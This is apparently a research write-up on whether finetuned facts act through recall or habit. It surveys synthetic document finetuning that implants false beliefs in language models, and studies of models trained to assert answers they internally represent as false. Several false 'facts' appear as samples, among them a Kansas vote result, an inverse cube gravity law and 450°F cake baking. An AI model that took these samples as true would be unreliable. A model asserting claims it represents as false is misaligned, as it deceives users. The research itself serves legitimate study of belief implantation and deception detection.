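With $f=4.5$, $c=-4.5$ and $r=0.8$, the ratio rises by 0.2. A model that relies entirely on retrieval scores 0.2 instead of 0, and a model with a pure habit scores 1.2 instead of 1. If the sentence is twice as forceful, so that $c=-9$, the scores are 0.4 and 1.4. The ratio is independent of the prompt's force, as intended, only if both models respond to prompts equally. If finetuning makes the model more responsive, $r$ is above 1 and the ratio is biased downwards.

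The experimenter can use Marlin to estimate $r$ by telling both models that Marlin replies in French, asking Marlin about the weather and measuring how far $L$ falls in each. If $L$ falls by 4.5 in the original model and by 3.6 in the finetuned one, $r$ is 0.8. The French sentence about Pangolin should then lower $L$ by only 3.6 in a finetuned model with nothing stored about Pangolin's language. Using −3.6 instead of −4.5 as the baseline brings the two scores back to 0 and 1. Because finetuning can affect facts and instructions differently, the experimenter should repeat the measurement with the plain instruction "Reply in French." If the two estimates of $r$ differ, the corrected ratio is uncertain by at least the gap between the values they give for it.

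This correction assumes that finetuning changed the model's response to sentences about Pangolin and Marlin by the same factor. It doesn't account for any extra resistance that comes from having seen Pangolin's name in training. The model trained on Pangolin documents without the statements about language is a better baseline, because its training was almost the same and included the same name. This baseline requires another finetuning run for each amount of training the experimenter wants to test, whereas the Marlin check needs only a few more prompts.

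## What happens when models finetuned on false facts are contradicted

The best evidence on how strongly a stored fact resists contradiction comes from researchers who finetuned models on false facts and then argued with them. Most of their experiments scored whether the model kept asserting the fact, whereas the Pangolin test scores a behaviour that follows from it.

### How synthetic document finetuning works

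Most of these researchers used synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which starts with a "universe context", a description of a world in which the chosen fact is true. In one description used by Slocum and colleagues, Kansas voters narrowly approved a constitutional amendment removing abortion rights in August 2022, by 52% to 48%. (In reality they rejected it.) Unexpectedly high turnout in conservative areas explained the result, and the consequences included an immediate ban on abortion after six weeks. These details make the fact more believable and answer questions that the fact alone would leave open, such as whether a year on Earth would still be the same length if gravity followed an inverse cube law.

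The next step is to extract separate facts from the description and have a language model write documents about each one. Donnelly and colleagues extracted 11 facts about Guild AI and its X100 models. For each fact, they generated 75 types of document and 40 ideas for each type, and GPT-4.1 wrote up to ten documents per idea. The final corpus had about half of the 330,000 documents this allows. Slocum's team also had a model criticise and revise each document. One round of revision strengthened the effect of training, but a second added nothing.

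Slocum and colleagues also tested which properties of the documents matter. Documents worked better when they agreed with the universe context and stated the fact directly. Realism mattered much less, and replacing invented experts and institutions with famous ones made no difference. Even starting every document with a notice that it was synthetic and false had little effect, except on the least plausible facts.

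Finally, the model trains on the documents by predicting each next token, as in pretraining. Slocum's 40,000 documents per fact came to about 20 million tokens. This text looks very different from a conversation with a user, so if the model later uses the fact while writing code for somebody, it has applied the fact to a kind of task that the documents didn't train it to do.

### The facts and the rival methods

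Slocum and colleagues taught 24 false facts, usually one at a time, to Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They sorted the facts by how much of the model's existing knowledge each one contradicted.

| Kind of fact | Example | Existing knowledge against it |
|---|---|---|
| After the model's knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of the event, but no basic knowledge |
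| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on closer inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

The Pangolin fact is most like the first kind, because the model has nothing to unlearn, but that kind gave the least informative results. The researchers chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime, and the false version was that the event never happened. That version was often already plausible to the original model. The original model also declined to answer about half of the open questions about these events, and the scores include only the questions that a model answered.

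Across all the facts, prior plausibility predicted fairly well how successful SDF was. The researchers estimated plausibility from the probability the original model gave to the false answer in two-option questions. On most measures of success, this probability accounted for about 60% of the variation between facts.

Slocum's team compared SDF with a persuasive system prompt asserting the fact and with AlphaEdit, a model-editing method that calculates a change to particular weights instead of training on text. AlphaEdit takes the model's internal state at the end of a phrase such as "the optimal temperature for cake baking" and changes the weights so that this state leads to 450°F instead of 350°F. This suits single associations, so the team had to break a whole universe context into short sentences to implant it. Very short sentences lost the context that connected them, and longer ones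 caused the edit to attach the new information to the wrong words.

### Using a fact and asserting it

Three of Slocum's tests scored how a model used the fact. In the first, the model did a practical task, such as writing code for a smart oven after learning that cakes bake at 450°F. In the second, it answered questions about consequences, such as safety rules in commercial bakeries. In the third, it made rough numerical estimates, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous responses.

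Models trained with SDF and models given the fact in a system prompt both used it consistently in the practical tasks, except when the fact was egregious. Edited models mostly didn't use it. One invented fact was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related by Fibonacci ratios. When asked to repair a trading algorithm, the SDF model built the theory into its solution and cited the fictional researcher credited with discovering it. The model with the theory in its system prompt did much the same. These tests therefore couldn't distinguish a fact in the weights from a fact in the prompt.

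The other tests scored whether the model still asserted the fact under pressure, and here the two methods gave very different results.

| Test | What the researchers added | Models trained with SDF | Models given the fact in a system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | A statement that finetuning had taught the model something false, and an instruction to answer from common sense | Asserted the false fact slightly less often | Asserted it much less often |
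| Criticism | A passage asserting the false fact, in which the model had to find errors | Usually missed the false fact, unless it was among the least plausible | Resisted less well |
| Debate | Four turns of argument from a second model | Mostly kept to the fact and often argued back | Often abandoned it |

The Kansas fact illustrates the first two tests. After the warning, the SDF model still reported that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, "according to verified information". The model with the false account in its system prompt replied that voters had defeated the amendment. When the SDF model had to find the error in a text describing the false result, it questioned a detail about the six-week ban but not the result.

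Slocum's team also presented models with facts about the outside world that conflicted with what the models had learned. The SDF models' responses usually kept both, often with vague remarks about the need for a nuanced understanding.

None of four ways of lengthening a model's reasoning consistently reduced its false answers either. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B, which can reason in writing before it answers, on six false facts and told it to look for contradictions. They tried up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning. The model switched which claim it supported during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one example, its reasoning included the usual advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but it still settled on 450°F.

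A model that quotes the exact margin of a vote that never happened is evidently recalling something from its training documents, so its persistence isn't evidence that training changed its behaviour directly. For Pangolin too, a high persistence ratio is evidence of such a change only if the model has accepted the contradiction.

The direct question about Pangolin's language is meant to check this, but one of Slocum's results shows how the check could mislead. The model trained on the inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but when asked to critique a text asserting the law, it correctly called the law false. It had apparently stored both versions, and the kind of task affected which one it used. A Pangolin model could likewise answer "French" to the direct question and then recall "German" when it replies about the weather, which would look like a habit even though the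 model retrieved a fact both times.

To guard against this, the experimenter can ask for the fact in several forms. Besides answering the direct question, the model could fill in the reply-language field of a settings file for Pangolin, or correct a short article about the chatbot. If the model gives French in all of these and still replies to the weather question in German, a habit becomes a more plausible explanation.

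### A detailed replacement works better than an argument

Slocum's team also tried giving the model a full alternative to the false fact, which warnings and arguments don't always do. They placed the model in a fictional setting where it could search the web, asked an open question about the fact, and began its reply with a search that returned a complete description of the true version. This reduced false answers substantially, and much more than warnings or debate did.

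Slocum and colleagues then ran the reverse experiment, giving the original model search results that described the false version and contradicted its pretraining. For most kinds of fact, it adopted the false version about as often as the SDF models had returned to the true one. They conclude that models are sensitive to authoritative text in general. A model that gives up a finetuned fact after reading such text has not necessarily learned it superficially, because models can give up facts from pretraining just as easily.

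The effect also depended on the source of the description. Search results had the largest effect, a system prompt had the smallest, and statements from a user were in between. User statements had more effect when the user sounded more confident and authoritative. For Pangolin, this suggests adding a version of the test in which the model retrieves a detailed article about the chatbot's French replies. The comparison models should receive the same article.

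Slocum's team counted answers instead of measuring log-odds, so we can't tell from their data whether the search results replaced the stored fact or outweighed it. A finetuned model can follow the prompt almost every time whether its persistence ratio is close to 0 or equal to 1, as in the invented cases A and C.

### Trust in the prompt can be trained

In Slocum's experiments, models abandoned facts given in a system prompt when put under pressure. To test whether training could make a model treat such facts more like its own knowledge, Sutradhar and Roger trained one to accept whatever fact appeared in a tag in its system prompt, a method they call prompt-conditioned SDF. They generated about ten thousand false facts in 31 subject areas and kept 200 to 500 documents about each.

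They then filled the tag with facts the model had never encountered. They measured the belief rate, which is the share of responses in which the model acts on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source. On simple questions about the new facts, the rate was 0.09 for the original Qwen3-8B. It rose to 0.65 after training on 100 facts, then by about 0.1 with each tenfold increase in the number of facts, reaching 0.86 at 10,000.

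Part of this rise may reflect whether the models named the prompt as their source, rather than whether they accepted the facts. When the original model went along with a tagged fact in the harder evaluations, it almost always named the prompt as the source, and such responses didn't count towards its belief rate. The new facts also came from the same generator as the training facts. The rate was lower on false facts from two public datasets, though it still rose with more training.

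The researchers compared this model with 25 SDF models, each trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact. On questions that required working out consequences or making an estimate, the prompt-conditioned model used most kinds of fact nearly as often as an SDF model did. But SDF models kept to the false fact more often when a question assumed the true version or a user pushed back. Another round of reinforcement learning made the prompt-conditioned model more resistant to push-back, though still less so than SDF models. As in Slocum's experiments, the two kinds of model differed mainly when the false fact was contradicted.

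The most important result for the Pangolin test is that training affects how much a model relies on its prompt. An experimenter could increase this reliance by accident. If every training document follows a system prompt stating that Pangolin replies in German, the model may learn to rely on such prompts to predict what comes next. The French sentence will then influence the finetuned model more than it influences the original, and the persistence ratio will be too low. Training on the documents without a system prompt avoids the problem.

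The experimenter could also use such training deliberately, by starting with a model trained to trust tagged facts, finetuning it on statements about Pangolin's German, and putting the French sentence in the tag. If the German replies depend on a recalled fact, the tagged sentence should be more likely to replace that fact. If the replies stayed German, distrust of the prompt would be a less likely explanation. The demonstration model would need the same initial training, because learning to act on tagged facts could also help a prompt override habits. This is a proposal, and Sutradhar and Roger's results on push-back suggest the trust would be far from complete.

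After prompt-conditioned SDF, their models also sometimes seemed to follow a fact as they would an instruction, writing in their reasoning that "the provided facts state" something before using it. A similar phrase about Pangolin's French would suggest that the model was following the prompt without treating the sentence as true. The absence of such phrases is informative only if nobody has trained the model to avoid them. Sutradhar and Roger's reinforcement learning trained models to avoid them by rewarding responses that used the fact without naming its source, and they warn that this makes their behavioural results harder to trust.

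### A model can state a fact without treating it as true

Reproducing a fact on request is a weak requirement, because a model might repeat a sentence and still give different answers whenever the question takes another form.

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, created models with this kind of inconsistency. They finetuned Qwen3.6-27B on questions paired with wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. The answers came in five degrees of wrongness. A mildly wrong answer might place the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, while the most extreme kind might have it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. After training, the researchers compared three measures on questions that they had kept out of the training data:

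- the answers that the model wrote freely
- the probabilities it gave to the true and false answers in a multiple-choice question
- the score from a truthfulness probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity and has learned from other statements to separate true from false

The model wrote answers about as wrong as those in its training data, but it still gave the true answers higher probabilities on multiple-choice questions. Answers like those in the training data had become harder to distinguish from true answers with the probe. These measures disagreed more as the training answers became more wrong.

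A second experiment was closer to teaching a model a single fact. The researchers chose 12 recent events for which the model strongly favoured the real outcome, and made two false datasets for each. For the first, they generated answers by instructing a model to assert a false outcome and never admit that it was false. For the second, they gave the model a description of a world in which the false outcome had happened, along with its consequences. They then removed the instructions and descriptions and finetuned models on only the questions and answers.

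To measure how far the true fact survived, they ran the probe on true and false statements about each event and calculated

$$\text{margin}=\frac{\text{mean score of true statements}-\text{mean score of false statements}}{\text{standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts}}$$

A positive margin means the probe still scores the true version higher. All the models trained on the first dataset asserted the false outcome, but their margins varied widely from fact to fact. Training on the second dataset left most margins below zero, which suggests that the false version had largely replaced the true one. Two models could therefore give the same false answer while differing internally.

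Models with larger margins also gave more misaligned answers to unrelated, general questions, with a correlation of 0.96 for the first dataset when the researchers left out one outlier, a fact about Pluto. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that asserting something while still representing it as false may cause the misalignment. This remains a hypothesis, because they used only a dozen facts and didn't manipulate the margin directly. The result also may not apply to SDF, which they didn't test, because question-answer pairs train a model to give false answers more directly than documents do.

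One of Slocum's experiments supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained a model on conversations in which a system prompt identified a set of facts as false and told the model to pretend they were true. When they removed the prompt, the model no longer asserted the facts. The training had apparently changed its behaviour only under that prompt.

#### How to check whether a model holds a fact

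A probe is useful here, but a favourable score evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will keep to a fact when challenged. When Slocum's team applied ordinary truthfulness probes, facts from a system prompt scored much like facts implanted by SDF. In both cases, the probes tended to classify the false version as true and the real one as false, except for the most egregious facts. Yet it was the prompted models that gave up their facts under pressure.

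One behavioural check is to ask questions where a false answer would harm somebody. Slocum and colleagues compared SDF models with a model instructed to pretend the false fact was true. Both asserted it when asked ordinary questions. When a false answer would have caused real harm, the pretending model asserted the subtle false facts and the false events from before its cutoff much less often than the SDF models did. This check distinguishes pretence from something more persistent, but it wouldn't distinguish a recalled fact from a strong habit of asserting it.

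The prompt can change what the model treats as true, which complicates these checks. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Google's Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, and found it very difficult to make Gemini abandon this identity. The effect was much weaker when they wrote "Pretend you are Qwen" instead. They also gave models roleplaying prompts from a dataset for measuring honesty, and telling the model to stop roleplaying and describe itself almost always restored its real identity.

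Smith and colleagues infer from the model's behaviour that some prompts change its beliefs while others only start a roleplay. If so, a model that contradicts an earlier answer does not necessarily treat the new answer as false. They acknowledge that the model may instead have been obeying the system prompt, but they think the weaker effect of the "pretend" prompt counts against this explanation.

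The Pangolin experimenter could use the same follow-up. After the French sentence and the weather question, they would tell the model to stop any roleplay and ask which language Pangolin really uses. If the model returns to "German", it may only have been playing along with the French sentence. But the follow-up also suggests that the earlier text was fiction, which could change the answer. The experimenter should therefore run a control conversation with the same follow-up after a true statement about Pangolin, such as its release date, to see whether the model withdraws true statements too.

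Unlike in these experiments, the original model has no true fact about Pangolin's language to preserve. The inconsistency could instead concern the model's own identity. A finetuned Qwen model may have learned that Pangolin speaks German but still identify as Qwen, which replies in the user's language. It might then answer every question about Pangolin correctly but reply in English when addressed as Pangolin, or reply in German only as role-play. The experimenter should therefore ask the model who it is, as well as questions about Pangolin, under both the neutral and the contradicting prompt.

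The disagreement between written answers and multiple-choice probabilities also affects how to confirm that the fact is stored. A model could answer "German" to an open question but give "English" a higher probability when offered the two as options. Recording both measures before and after the contradiction would show whether the French sentence changed only the model's written answers or also the probabilities it gives the options.

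### No direct run of the test was found

A brief search found no published study that finetunes a model only on declarative statements about a behaviour, contradicts those statements in the prompt, and compares the resulting behaviour with that of the original model and a demonstration model. Several SDF studies include parts of this test.

| Experiment | What the prompt contradicted | What the researchers scored | What is missing |
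|---|---|---|---|
| Slocum and colleagues, search results | The false fact itself, with a detailed replacement | Answers to questions about the fact | Behaviour that depends on the fact; a model trained on demonstrations |
| Sutradhar and Roger, push-back | The false fact itself, by appeal to authoritative sources | Whether the model still asserted the fact | The same two parts |
| Donnelly and colleagues, denial of evaluation | A condition of the rule about the section sign | Use of the section sign | A contradiction of the rule; training on statements alone |

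Donnelly's experiment is the closest because it scored a behaviour, although the model had also learned that behaviour from demonstrations. The final model could still describe the rule when asked, with or without the system prompt that identified it as an X100. A prompt contradicting the rule would therefore have tested whether the stored rule still affected the model's behaviour after the demonstrations.

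An experimenter could run this test directly with Slocum's materials and little new work. The model trained to treat 450°F as the normal temperature for cakes would receive a search result with an article recommending 350°F, then a request for the smart-oven code that doesn't mention cake temperatures again. The score would be the log-odds of 450 over 350 at the point where the code sets the temperature. The original model would get the same article and task. The experimenter would create the demonstration model by training another copy on examples of oven code that use 450°F but don't include the claim that this is the normal temperature.

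In the cake example, the original model already strongly favours 350°F, so an article recommending that temperature may have little effect on its code. Suppose the article lowers the log-odds from −8 to −9 in the original model and from 3 to −4 in the finetuned one. The persistence ratio is then 5/11, or 0.45, but the fall could come partly from the original model having reached a floor. The demonstration model would help to check this, because it starts at the same log-odds as the SDF model and would fall by a similar amount if the floor were the cause. An article recommending a third temperature, such as 400°F, would avoid the floor, and the log-odds would then compare 450 with 400. An invented chatbot such as Pangolin also avoids it, since the original model has no strong preference between German and French. Training a second copy on the opposite fact would also test whether the behaviour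 depends on the fact, without setting the prompt against what the model learned in finetuning.

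## Evidence from gradients and activations

The persistence ratio can't always distinguish a recalled fact from a trained habit. An experimenter with the model's weights can look for the difference inside the model. Gradients show how training on a sentence changes the weights. Activations, the numbers a model computes while processing a prompt, show what the changed weights do when the model is asked a question.

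### Definitions from reliable and unreliable sources

Krasheninnikov et al. (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, collected evidence from both gradients and activations. They took facts about famous people and replaced each person's name with a random string, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. They then finetuned Pythia 2.8B on definitions, which linked a string to a name, and on questions with answers, such as xyz's occupation (queen). Each definition began with one of two tags, also random strings. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers in the training text, while those with the unreliable tag never did.

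In a second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new strings, some with each tag. It learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well. Afterwards, it answered questions about a string better if the definition had carried the reliable tag, even though all the new definitions were correct. The difference was small but statistically significant. When asked directly for the name behind a string, the model did even better if the definition had carried a third tag, new to the model, than if it had carried the reliable one, and the researchers say they are unsure why.

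The experiment matters for Pangolin because two equally well-learned statements affected later answers differently. Krasheninnikov and colleagues considered two explanations. Training on a definition might change the answers more when the tag is reliable, or the model might store both kinds of definition and retrieve the reliable ones more often.

#### Measuring gradient alignment

The gradient of a text lists, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the text, and training moves the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient. If the gradients of a definition and a question-answer pair point the same way, training on the definition will also make the answer more probable.

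Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured this with

$$\text{alignment}=\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i,j}\rho(d_i,q_{ij})$$

where $d_i$ is the gradient of definition $i$, $q_{ij}$ the gradient of the $j$th question-answer pair about the same string, $n$ the number of definitions and $k$ the number of questions about each. Each gradient is an average over the tokens of a text. For $\rho$ they used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. They computed it during the first stage, on second-stage definitions that the model had not yet seen. The gradients were more aligned for definitions with the reliable tag.

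One hypothesis was that training in small batches favours aligned gradients. In line with this, the effect of the tags weakened with larger batches and almost disappeared when each step used nearly all the data. But the model also became worse at everything else, so this result doesn't settle the cause.

An experimenter can adapt the measure to Pangolin by replacing the question-answer pair with $L$, the log-odds of German over French. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss on "Pangolin replies in German", $\nabla L$ the gradient of $L$, and $\eta$ the size of a small training step. The step changes $L$ by about $-\eta\,g\cdot\nabla L$. Calculating this change under both prompts gives the persistence ratio after one step:

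$$\text{persistence ratio}\approx\frac{g\cdot\nabla L_{\text{contradicted}}}{g\cdot\nabla L_{\text{neutral}}}$$

The step size cancels in the ratio. If the products were −0.018 with the French sentence and −0.020 without it (invented numbers), the ratio would be 0.9, and the experimenter could calculate it before any finetuning. This use of gradients is a proposal, and the formula covers only one small step of plain gradient descent, whereas finetuning takes many steps and usually rescales the gradients. It would therefore be better to repeat the calculation on several versions of the model saved during finetuning. If the ratio rose from one version to the next, that would suggest that later training was building a habit.

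Gradient alignment alone can't show whether the model retrieves the fact when it replies. Suppose training stores the fact in certain weights, and the model uses them whenever it replies as Pangolin. Changing those weights then affects the probability of both the sentence and the reply, so their gradients align. The gradients also align if the sentence and the reply merely share weights that make German more likely. In either case, training on the sentence will change the behaviour.

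#### A probe that depends on word order

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the retrieval explanation by examining the model's activations while it answered questions. If the model retrieved a definition according to its tag, the activations might reveal which tag a string's definition had carried. The researchers trained a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of activations, to predict the tag. They trained a second probe to predict whether the string had had a definition at all. Guessing would be right half the time.

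In the standard definitions, the order was tag, string, name. Both probes failed on models trained with this order but succeeded when the order was string, tag, name. The tags affected learning with either order.

The likely reason is the reversal curse, the finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". The model learns to predict the tag from the string when the string comes first, so it can retrieve the tag when the string appears in a question. It never has to make that prediction when the tag comes first. Krasheninnikov and colleagues conclude that, for the standard order, the model probably doesn't work out during the test which tag a definition had. They find it plausible that the model retrieves only what it has stored from reliable definitions and gets noise for other strings, but they can't see why a probe would then fail to distinguish real information from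 noise.

A failed linear probe is only some evidence that the information is absent, and a successful one doesn't prove that the model uses the information. The researchers point out that their two explanations could both be true. Gradient alignment could explain why training favours reliable definitions, and selective retrieval could describe how the trained weights implement that preference. Evans also allows for a mixture of the two when a model reasons from several facts.

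If the documents always mention German before the name, as in "German is the language of Pangolin", a probe could fail because the model may never learn to recall the language from the name. The documents should therefore often put the name first. A probe could also succeed when the model hasn't recalled the fact, because a model about to write German may represent German anyway. To check for this, the experimenter can train the probe on direct questions about many chatbots' languages, then run it on the original model with the instruction "Reply in German." If the probe still gives a positive result, it is detecting the language the model is about to write.

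### Changes that training makes in advance

#### A vector in place of a fact

The constant vectors found by Wang and colleagues are the most direct evidence for reshaping. Wang and colleagues finetuned with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains small additional matrices. To test whether a vector was enough, they averaged what a trained LoRA matrix added at different tokens, then added that average to the original model in place of the matrix. On a task about numerical functions, the vector reproduced much of the finetuned model's generalisation, though less reliably. For models trained to make safe choices, they also looked up which words the vector would make more likely, and the top ten included "cautious", "lowering" and words for reduction in Chinese and Russian.

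A constant vector looks like a habit with nothing to recall, but that depends on where it is added. When Wang and colleagues trained vectors directly for the task about risky and safe choices, they added the vector at the last token before the answer, where it could push the choice one way. In another task, the training text gave the distances and directions between real cities and a disguised one with a code name such as "City 12345". There they added the vector only at the code name and tested whether the model could identify the city and answer further questions about it. A vector added at a name can supply information that the rest of the model still has to use, which is much closer to a stored fact. Finding that training added a constant vector for Pangolin therefore wouldn't be enough to establish direct reshaping. The experimenter would also need to know whether the vector acts at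 the name or just before the reply.

It might be hard to identify the learned vector by comparing it with other vectors. A vector that makes the model treat the code name as London would be expected to resemble the difference between the activations for "London" and for the code name. The learned vectors had little similarity to this difference, and vectors from repeated training runs had little similarity to each other. Most of these results also come from finetuning a single layer, one of the successive stages of the model's computation. Finetuning all the layers produced almost no out-of-context reasoning in the function and city tasks.

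A reshaped tendency may not give the predicted persistence ratio of 1. Wang and colleagues added the same vector to every prompt, yet the model made risky choices only after a trigger. They suggest that the vector worked by changing attention, the mechanism by which a model draws information from earlier tokens. When they restored the original model's attention queries at the last token in all layers, the trigger stopped working, though they call this evidence preliminary. If a constant vector can change what a model takes from its prompt, a habit could weaken or strengthen when the French sentence appears, without any recall. The matched demonstration model shows how large this effect is for a known habit.

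#### Ordering the elements during training

Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, claim that the core of the reasoning happens during training. They added new tokens to a model and trained only their embeddings, the vectors that represent them at the model's input. The training questions covered relations between the new tokens, such as a < b and b < c, and the test questions covered relations that followed from these, such as a < c.

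An earlier version, *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning* (2025), reports results for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. With the fuller of two training sets, Llama's accuracy on such chains was 61% when the answer required two steps and 90% when it required nine. Longer chains should have been harder if the model worked through them while answering. The learned embeddings also formed a curve similar to that of the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 99. Training seems to have put the new tokens in order, so that the model only had to compare two positions to answer.

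I find this interpretation attractive, but not well established. The fuller training set contained the reverse of each tested relation, for example that the ninth token was not smaller than the first, so the model could have answered by reversing one trained statement. The ordered curve appeared only after averaging the embeddings from ten runs. For equality, accuracy fell from 57% to 45% as chains grew from two steps to four, which is closer to what I would expect from step-by-step reasoning.

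The technique could be useful for Pangolin if the experimenter added a new token for the chatbot's name and trained only its embedding on the statements. The finetuned model would behave exactly like the original on any prompt without the name, so finetuning couldn't have made it worse at using prompts in general. But the French sentence would contain the name, so the two models could still differ in how they use that sentence. It is also unknown whether an embedding trained on statements could produce German replies.

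#### Associating a fact with its implication

*Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of how training could form a derived conclusion. Suppose the training text says that Alice lives in Paris, that Alice speaks French and that Raul lives in Paris. A model may then conclude that Raul speaks French. If the text says that Alice codes in Java instead of saying that she speaks French, the model may conclude that Raul codes in Java. The researchers argue that both conclusions come from the same tendency to associate things that occur together.

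The researchers tested five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on invented people. The training text gave a first fact, such as a city, for everyone and a second, such as a language, for only 20% of them. For the others, the researchers ranked ten candidates for the second fact by probability, with 0 as the best rank. When the cities and languages matched in reality, the correct language had an average rank between 0 and 0.13. For invented links, such as between a sport and a kind of music, the correct answer's average rank was between 0.15 and 4.55.

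The second range is less impressive than it looks, because five of the ten candidates were the wrong kind of answer, such as a sport where the question called for music. A model that had learned only to choose the right kind would have an average rank of 2. Of the 20 results for invented links, three were no better than that and 17 were better, some by a wide margin. Four examples per link were sometimes enough to beat an average rank of 2.

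In the theoretical part, the researchers explain this using a transformer reduced to one attention layer, which multiplies each token's vector by a value matrix and then by an output matrix. They found that a model with two separate matrices learned to draw the conclusion about Raul, while a model with a single combined matrix didn't, although both can represent the same functions. They prove that gradient descent on separate matrices favours solutions in which the product of the two has a small nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values).

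A simplified example shows why this matters. Let the rows stand for "lives in Paris" and "speaks French" and the columns for Alice and Raul:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&x\end{pmatrix}$$

The training text sets the other three entries to 1 but never mentions $x$, the entry for whether Raul speaks French. For $x\le 1$ the nuclear norm is $\sqrt{4+(1-x)^2}$, which falls from 2.24 at $x=0$ to its minimum of 2 at $x=1$, and above 1 the norm rises again. A learner that minimizes the nuclear norm therefore sets $x$ to 1, meaning that Raul speaks French, while one that minimizes the sum of the squared entries leaves $x$ at 0.

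In this example, the model learns the conclusion about Raul during training, so contradicting only the premise might not remove it. However, the theory shows only how a derived conclusion could form, not that larger models depend on one, because a one-layer model has no later layer in which to reason from a recalled fact. The theory also casts doubt on training with demonstrations for other chatbots. Berglund and colleagues gave their model descriptions of every chatbot but demonstrations for only some, the same pattern as Huang's people with cities and languages. The rise in accuracy might have come from associating descriptions with behaviours rather than from learning to look descriptions up.

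### Evidence for recall while answering

*Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) describes a mechanism that fits retrieval better. In this account, finetuning stores a fact by changing the weights of some components, while other components, formed in pretraining, query the stored fact and process it into an implication. A model that already knows that Parisians speak French needs to learn only that Alice lives in Paris to infer that she speaks French. Similarly, pretraining would already have taught the model to write German for any character it describes as a German speaker, and finetuning would only have to teach it to describe Pangolin as one.

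This works less well when finetuning has to supply every fact. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models failed completely to combine two synthetic facts from separate finetuning documents when they didn't write out their reasoning. Accuracy for Llama 3 8B Instruct was above zero when the two facts appeared in the same document or in the prompt. A Pangolin experiment that relies on the link to Latent is therefore likely to show weak effects if one document names the maker and another the language. Putting both facts in the same documents would help, but would also make it easier for the model to draw the conclusion about Latent's assistant during training.

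#### Recall depends on the state before the answer

In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee found a part of a model's activity that can switch recall on and off. They taught Pythia-410M the capitals of invented countries in sentences such as "The capital of X is Y." The model then failed to give the capital when prompted with the list entry "- Capital of X:". To learn why, they examined the hidden state (the activations at one token and layer) immediately before the answer.

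Replacing this one state with the state from the ordinary sentence while the model processed a list entry raised recall from 0.000 to 0.963. The reverse replacement lowered recall with the ordinary sentence from 0.997 to 0.023. Neither a random state of the same size nor a replacement at the country's name restored recall. The capital was evidently stored throughout, and the form of the question determined whether the model could retrieve it.

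A replacement state from a sentence about a different country's capital worked almost as well, with recall of 0.951, and one from a sentence about a country's currency gave 0.946. The inserted state therefore can't have supplied the right capital, but it seems to have enabled the model to recall one. Adding a single fixed direction, calculated from prompts ending in "is" and prompts ending in a colon, raised recall to 0.921.

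#### Keep the last words the same

The final words of the question had a large effect on this state. Across a set of wordings chosen in advance, average recall was 0.02 when only the last word matched the training sentence, 0.42 when the last two did, 0.59 for three and 0.97 for four. Adding an unrelated 30-token passage before the question changed little. Recall went from 0.995 to 1.000 with the ordinary sentence and stayed at 0.000 with the list entry.

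In the Pangolin test, the French sentence should therefore come before the question, and the question and everything after it should be identical in every cell. If the prompt were "What is the weather like? Note that Pangolin replies in French," its last words would differ from those of a neutral prompt that ended with the question. The German replies might then disappear because the model could no longer retrieve the stored fact, regardless of the note's content, and the persistence ratio would be too low. In a chat format, a marker that opens the assistant's turn always comes last, but the words before it should still match.

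The rule also applies to the direct question about Pangolin's language. An experimenter can word the question several ways, but should ask each version under both prompts and compare the two answers. If recall fails under both prompts, more training on the same statements may not fix it, since quadrupling the training steps left the Pythia model's recall with the list entry at zero. Writing 5% of the facts in five different forms did help, raising recall with the list entry to 0.381 for facts that appeared only as statements.

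These experiments measured recall of a name rather than a behaviour, and used small models without chat training. Qwen2.5-1.5B was less sensitive and already recalled 60% of the capitals with the list entry. The matched neutral sentence is still necessary because unrelated passages suppressed stored answers in Xie and colleagues' experiments.

### How the prompt and the memory compete

When a prompt contradicts a stored fact, both can affect the model's scores for possible next tokens. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) studied prompts that gave the wrong capital for a country. They found that some attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, promoted the remembered capital, while others promoted the one in the prompt. Strengthening or weakening a head could change the answer. In *Competition of Mechanisms*,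 Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) found that some heads attend to the false answer in the prompt and lower its score, which favours the remembered answer.

These results show that components compete, but the persistence ratio depends on whether the memory still contributes when the French sentence is present. If it does, the two effects add. If the French sentence stops the recall, or stops the recalled fact from affecting the reply, it has displaced the memory. A head that lowers the score of "French" contributes nothing until the French sentence appears, so a ratio above 1 might come from a memory that acts only when something contradicts it.

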